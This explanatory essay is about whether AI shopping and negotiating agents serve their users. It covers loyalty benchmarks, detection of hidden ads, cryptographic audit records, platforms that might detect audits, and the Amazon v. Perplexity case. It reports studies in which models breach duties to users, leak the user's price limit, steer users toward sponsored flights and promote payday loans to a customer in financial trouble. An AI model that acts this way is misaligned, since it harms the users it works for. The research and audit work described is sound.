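An agent can close a deal and still breach its duties to its user. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, had agents negotiate refunds, bills and sales, and checked the logs against the five duties that agency law sets for human agents. Of the agreements reached, 48% breached at least one duty, and the rate for individual models ranged from 18% to 96%. In a test with a rule-based agent, a single sentence disclosing the user's limit eliminated all the agent's gains from negotiating.

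Fixed checks on logs work for prices and form fields, but less well for conversation. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents leak information that the other side could exploit, and uses a language model to score the answers. The correlation between its scores and those of four human raters was 0.93 for how faithfully agents handled manipulative evidence and 0.78 for leaks. That is good enough to rank models, but the scorer could still be wrong in any single case.

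A separate project, also called Loyal Agents, is a collaboration between Stanford and Consumer Reports, the US product-testing organisation. It aims to make agents "loyal by design" (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Loyal Agents*). As part of the project, *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) provides a framework, dataset and results for testing what it calls observable contractual loyalty, without having to guess the software's intent.

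Consumer Reports also plans to test benchmarks for the duty of loyalty. Greenwood's *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents* reports that a speaker at a Stanford workshop had made a similar request, for standard tests of what companies promise about their agents, like Consumer Reports' tests of product reliability. Shoppers could then compare two assistants' loyalty scores. The scores would need frequent updates, because an assistant can change overnight.

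### Detecting ads inside an answer

If a company mixed ads into its answers, an auditor would first have to find them. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues tested how well software finds such ads when advertisers change their style to avoid detection (*Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, 2026).

Researchers trained detectors on a public collection of answers from AI search tools, with ads inserted by language models. They then had language models write new ads for the same products in four styles, each either open or subtle and either emotional or factual. Subtle ads were harder to detect than open ones, and factual ads were usually harder to detect than emotional ones.

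The table compares the familiar style with subtle, factual ads written by newer models. ModernBERT, BERT and MiniLM are small language models, and the last two detectors use older, lighter methods. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision.

| Detector | Misses, familiar style | Misses, subtle factual ads | Ad-free answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labelling each token | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
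| BERT, labelling each token | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.6% |
| MiniLM, judging pairs of sentences | 6.2% | 37.3% | 1.0% |
| Random forest | 8.6% | 57.0% | 5.3% |
| Support-vector machine | 18.8% | 49.2% | 40% |

False alarms matter most when ads are rare. If 100 out of 10,000 answers contained a subtle factual ad, the ModernBERT detector would find 99 of them and wrongly flag about 22 other answers. The random forest would find 43 and wrongly flag about 530, so more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

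The best detector's impressive results come from ads that researchers inserted into finished answers. No public collection of real ads of this kind existed when Heineking and colleagues did their work. An ad that a model writes together with the rest of the answer may be harder to detect.

### Records that make an audit possible

An auditor examining the Lisbon booking a year later needs to know what the registry and the booking site contained when the booking was made. Three kinds of record would help, and each relies on standard cryptography.

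With a signed listing, the guesthouse search company signs its tool's description with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If a marketplace that copies the listing changes "300 guesthouses" to "30 guesthouses", the check fails. The signature proves who signed the text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the description is true.

An append-only log records each change to a registry. For each entry, the registry computes a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the data changes. Each new hash also covers everything before it, so nobody can quietly delete or rewrite an old entry. If the hashes are arranged in a tree, as is common, the registry can prove that any one of a million entries is in the log by supplying about 20 hashes.

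Websites' security certificates already have such logs, called Certificate Transparency. In 2015, Google used them to discover that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission. But a log's owner could show different versions to different people, so several independent parties need to compare their copies.

A registry log that includes sales could show that a competitor bought a sponsored position on 2 May and that the guesthouse tool disappeared on 3 May. The timing would justify an investigation, but the tool may have disappeared because its server stopped working.

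The last kind of record is a stored shortlist. For each search, the booking site would save all the candidates, their scores and the ten hotels it returned. Every evening it would publish one hash covering the day's records. The records could stay private, which matters because they reveal people's travel plans. If a court or auditor later asked for the Lisbon search and the site had replaced that record, the day's records would no longer match the published hash.

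The site could still save a false record in the first place. An auditor can catch some false entries by comparing the record with the ten results that the user's agent received and kept. There is no second copy for the hotels that the site left out, so the auditor has to check those by rerunning the ranking code on that day's data.

These records don't prove good motives, because even an accurate log would show only which ranking weights the search company chose, not why it chose them.

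### Whether a platform can recognise the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests because their software detected the tests and cut emissions during them. An intermediary could similarly detect an audit and change its behaviour while being audited. Lurie and colleagues' accounts averaged about 1,400 conversations each and drew on only 335 prompts, a pattern few real users would produce. There is no evidence that OpenAI treated these accounts differently.

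Auditors can make this kind of cheating harder by having volunteers run some of the same requests from their own accounts. If the simulated accounts get noticeably better results, the platform may have recognised them. Keeping some tests secret also helps. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) wrote 25 of their loyalty tests only after finishing training their models, so the models could not have learned the answers.

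### Who pays the auditor

An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. In a field experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that checked their pollution. Some factories instead received a randomly assigned auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others would recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in how auditors were paid.

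The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and can't have sold the company related services in the previous year. These rules only partly protect the auditor's independence, because the company still chooses its auditor.

Auditors from outside a platform can have interests of their own. Robinson's count of ChatGPT ads comes from Evertune, which sells a marketing platform to brands that worry about how they appear in AI answers. Adblock Plus (2026), which tested ads in ChatGPT and Copilot, makes ad-blocking software. One of the four researchers behind the census of ads in MCP servers works for Google. These interests don't make the findings wrong, but they are a good reason to prefer audits with published prompts and raw data.

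Consumer Reports is more independent than most because it is a nonprofit that sells subscriptions and accepts no advertising, but its website earns commissions when readers buy through its shopping links. Its *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Visa among the participants in a Loyal Agents workshop. It makes sense to consult those companies because they know how agents work, but they shouldn't decide what counts as passing an audit.

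### Rules that forbid testing

Many platforms' terms of service ban the automated access or fake accounts that outside audits need. In their study of Google's AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from sites such as Reddit that prohibit automated access, so they could not check some of the sources that the summaries cited. Pouryousef and colleagues excluded 13 directories of MCP servers because the directories blocked crawlers.

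Companies can also shut down an audit in progress. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of the researchers behind the browser extension Ad Observer and accused them of collecting data without permission, although volunteers had installed the extension themselves.

Researchers in the United States face less criminal risk than they once did. In 2020, a federal district court ruled that breaking a website's terms of service isn't by itself a crime under the main anti-hacking law. The researchers who brought the case wanted to create fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination. Despite the ruling, a company can still close an auditor's accounts or sue for breach of contract.

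The Digital Services Act gives qualifying researchers a right to publicly accessible data from the largest platforms when they study risks to society. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly because its terms prohibited these researchers from collecting such data. The right doesn't cover smaller companies, so a small tool directory that sells its top positions can still block auditors from collecting its data.

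## Agents built to answer only to the user

Audits and legal duties protect a user only if a regulator, researcher or company acts. Users can also take some precautions without anyone's consent, and the easiest is to add one sentence to the request.

### Asking for a table

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated Wu and colleagues' sponsorship experiments and then tested what a customer could do about the results. They used ten open-weight models, several small enough to run on a laptop, and two OpenAI models from the original study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. In the main experiment, each model answered 100 requests for a flight to Mumbai. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the unsponsored one, on a similar schedule, cost $500 to $700.

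The original findings mostly held up. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten recommended it more often to customers who seemed wealthy. GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight in 61% of trials, compared with about 70% in the original study. GPT-4o's rate fell from about 71% to 45%, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime.

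In tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Maier and colleagues also varied the customer's wealth and the site's commission. Increasing the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 raised the rate by about 80 percentage points, while increasing the commission from 1% to 20% changed it by at most 7 points. This supports the earlier finding that mentioning a sponsor matters much more than how much the sponsor pays.

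The exact rates are less reliable, because they depend on the model that classifies the answers. Three classifiers labeled 47%, 65% and 71% of the same 1,000 answers as recommendations of the sponsored flight. An early attempt produced a rate of 4.7%, because the classifier reached its token limit before it output a classification.

The researchers then added one of four short requests to the customer's message. These are the rates at which the models still recommended the sponsored flight:

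| Added request | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

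The choice of classifier hardly changed the results in the last row. Asking for a table also worked better than an operator's instruction to serve only the customer, which reduced GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%.

Maier and colleagues suggest that the table works because it puts the prices side by side, which leaves the model little room to favour anyone. The table also doesn't require the model to disobey its operator. Developers train models to put operators' instructions above users', which may be why gpt-oss-120b still recommended the sponsored flight 13% of the time when told to disregard the operator's instructions. Asking the model to act as an adviser was the least effective because some models seemed to treat the request as role-play. The request made no difference to Gemma 4 E4B.

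The paper's title overstates the table's effect. The request also included a rule to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and a similar rule without a table achieved 97% of the reduction in the open-weight models. Nobody tested a table without the rule. The rule was also bound to help in this experiment, because the sponsored flight was always more expensive. A traveller who would pay extra for a direct flight needs a different rule. A table can compare only the flights the model has received, so it can't reduce the shortlist loss.

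Payday loans are a harder problem. The two OpenAI models promoted them to a customer in financial trouble in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers didn't try their four requests here, but a table would probably fail because the customer wants advice, not a choice between listed products. A table of payday lenders would only identify the cheapest payday loan. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers have to train models not to promote such products. This seems possible, since Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted them in the original study.

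The payday figures may be somewhat too high. The researchers counted every answer that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if the answer was a warning. They checked 30 answers and estimated that fewer than 2% were miscounted this way, but 30 answers are too few to rule out an error rate several times higher.

### Building the precautions into the agent

Maier and colleagues would like schools to teach people to ask for a table. Most people will forget, so it would be more reliable to build the habit into the agent. For the Lisbon request, such an agent could work like this:

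1. It asks what matters to the user and turns the answers into fields, such as total price, distance to the centre and quietness.
2. It searches several registries, booking sites and search services, as well as hotels' own websites.
3. It merges duplicates, removes the sales text and shuffles the list.
4. It compares the rooms on the user's fields only.
5. It shows any commission that it or a supplier would earn on each room.
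6. It saves the rejected rooms and shows the best few next to its choice.

Each step addresses a different kind of steering. The costs below assume, as in the earlier examples, 5 cents per search and 8 cents each time a large model compares the options:

| Measure | Steering it counters | What it misses | Extra cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields chosen by the user | Leading questions, praise and badges | Wishes the user forgets to mention | Up to a minute of the user's time |
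| Three more searches | Options left out by one service | Options that no service lists | 15 cents, and a few seconds if they run at the same time |
| A second comparison in reverse order | Paid positions at the top of a list | Options left out | 8 cents |
| Commissions shown | Paid promotion | Payments that nobody declares | Almost nothing |
| Rejected options kept | Steering that the user can recognise afterwards | Options the agent never received | Storage, and time to read them |

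The extra searches are usually worth the money. In the earlier example, a search that always found the omitted room was worth 1 euro per request, so three searches costing 15 cents in total pay off if they find it at least 15% of the time. For a tube of toothpaste, the searches could cost more than the user would save, so the agent should search less when less is at stake.

Searching more services helps only if their listings differ. If three services each miss 20% of suitable rooms independently, only 0.8% of those rooms are missing from all three. But many tool marketplaces copy the official MCP Registry, and a small guesthouse may be missing from every booking site. Each additional search also reveals the user's travel plans to another service.

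Shuffling the rooms once makes a model's position bias random but doesn't remove it. Comparing them in both orders can reveal the bias. Suppose a model always picks the better of two rooms when that room comes first, but only 60% of the time when it comes second. The model then picks the better room both times in 60% of cases and gives two different answers in the other 40%. When the answers differ, the order affected the choice, and the agent can ask the user.

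The agent should remove sales text before the model reads it, since Wang found that a warning about commercial partners changed only Claude's choices. Ordinary software can then compare numbers such as price and distance, so praise will not affect the result.

Commissions are the hardest item to fill in, because most ads in tool results don't include a disclosure of the commercial relationship. An honest agent would write "unknown" rather than zero in those cases.

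Steering is easier to notice when an agent shows the rooms it rejected. A user who sees that the agent chose a room at 160 euros over one at 120 can ask why.

### Who controls the agent

A company that earns commissions could build all of this into its agent and later remove it without telling anyone. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) therefore argue that the user should control the agent.

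Kapoor and colleagues distinguish representatives, such as lawyers, who act for one side, from go-betweens, such as matchmakers, who deal with both. Today's large platforms are go-betweens that also set the terms of the deal and take a share for themselves. Kapoor and colleagues expect most successful agents to follow the same model, and call them platform agents, because platform companies already have the users and the data and need to earn back their investment in AI.

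A platform agent that handles someone's email, shopping and calendar for years would have as much knowledge of that person as a close friend. It could use this knowledge to influence the user much more precisely than an ad system relying on statistical patterns. Users would also lose the benefit of that knowledge if they switched to a competitor, so they would be less likely to leave. This weakens the main restraint on steering, which is the platform's fear of losing users.

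An agent advocate would represent only its user and run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. It could collect offers from several platforms, leave out their ads and contact sellers directly. Kapoor and colleagues make three demands to bring about such agents.

The first is public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own. An advocate built on a closed model depends on a company that may change its strategy. Downloadable models are safer, but their licences may forbid uses that take revenue from the developer's platform. Kapoor and colleagues want democratic governments to fund a public alternative, including affordable computing for people whose devices can't run a good model.

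The second demand is interoperability, meaning that agents from different makers can work together. This requires shared protocols, such as MCP, and credentials that show what an agent can do and who is responsible for it. The proposal also includes clearinghouses, independent services that would check transactions between agents for fraud and collusion.

The third is market regulation. Competition authorities could forbid platforms from blocking agents from their websites, or require them to offer agents a direct software connection. Senator Warner's bill would do something similar for the largest platforms. Users should also be able to take their data with them when they change agents.

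### Objections to agent advocates

Advocates may have to use weaker models. In late 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and models that fit on a laptop are further behind. If an agent avoids a 30-euro loss from steering but makes mistakes that cost 40 euros, its user is worse off. But a user's own agent has less to withstand than the models in Maier and colleagues' experiments, where the sponsorship came from the operator's instructions. Users who run their own agents would write those instructions themselves, though sellers could still influence the agents through listings and tool results.

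Cost is another obstacle. A 2,400-euro computer that lasts four years costs 50 euros a month before electricity, while ChatGPT is free with ads. Kapoor and colleagues expect small companies to spread the cost by running advocates for many subscribers, but acknowledge that these companies might change direction later. The companies would face the same temptation to earn commissions. Open models and portable data would at least make it easier for users to leave.

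The security objection is more serious. An advocate needs access to accounts and payment methods, which large platforms have more staff to protect. A criminal could also run an advocate, and two users' agents could collude against a third person. Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials and clearinghouses partly for these reasons, though they admit that keeping any agent loyal to its user is far from solved.

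An advocate would still need a registry or search service to find the guesthouse. Kapoor and colleagues accept that the advocate would depend on "some" matchmaking service, but argue that it could monitor these services and switch between them more easily than a person could. Switching works if good alternatives exist. They also doubt that clearinghouses would become the new platforms, because each would perform only one function. That seems too optimistic, since a clearinghouse that most sellers require could exclude an agent from the market by refusing its transactions.

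### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent can compare shops only if those shops let it in. Amazon wants to decide which agents may enter its store, and its lawsuit against Perplexity is the main test of that position.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers directly.

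Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. It argued that Comet entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission and without identifying itself as an agent. Perplexity replied that the customers were the ones using Amazon's website, and compared its assistant to a browser that fills in a delivery address.

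Each side also questioned the other's motives. Perplexity told the court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon denied this and said it was worried about a "degraded shopping experience" (FindLaw). Both concerns are plausible, since an agent that skips ads costs Amazon money and an outside agent with access to someone's account is a security risk.

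On 9 March 2026, a district court sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' accounts. The judge found that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if a customer had given theirs. Vimal (2026) reports in *US court overturns Amazon injunction against Perplexity AI* that the order was on hold during the appeal.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order on 4 August. It held that Comet's assistant is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using agents (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

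Amazon had also argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product for the customer. The judges found this evidence of harm weak and abstract, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). On 10 September, the court refused Amazon's request for a rehearing, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

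The decision is narrow because it concerns a preliminary order, covers only the two anti-hacking laws, and depends on how Comet works. Cooley warns that a company could still be liable if its own servers contact the store directly or its agent acts more independently. The ruling therefore offers more protection to agents that work through the user's computer, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend, than to agents that shop overnight from a data centre.

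The decision also doesn't require Amazon to admit anyone. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new personal agent, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's view that outside shopping agents should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as delivery apps should with restaurants. Amazon also said Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see users' passwords. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

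The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The case is back in the district court, which does not appear to have ruled on the new complaint by early December.

The dispute suggests that the credentials Kapoor and colleagues propose would make agents easier to exclude, unless regulators also forbid websites from blocking them. Amazon wanted Comet's assistant to identify itself in the text a browser sends to each website, and SCC Online notes that this would have allowed Amazon to block it.

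Contract law could also shift the risk to customers, who have accepted Amazon's terms. The appeals court said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through those terms. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. Amazon could also close their accounts, and someone with years of purchases and a paid Prime membership may not want to risk that to save a few euros on a kettle.
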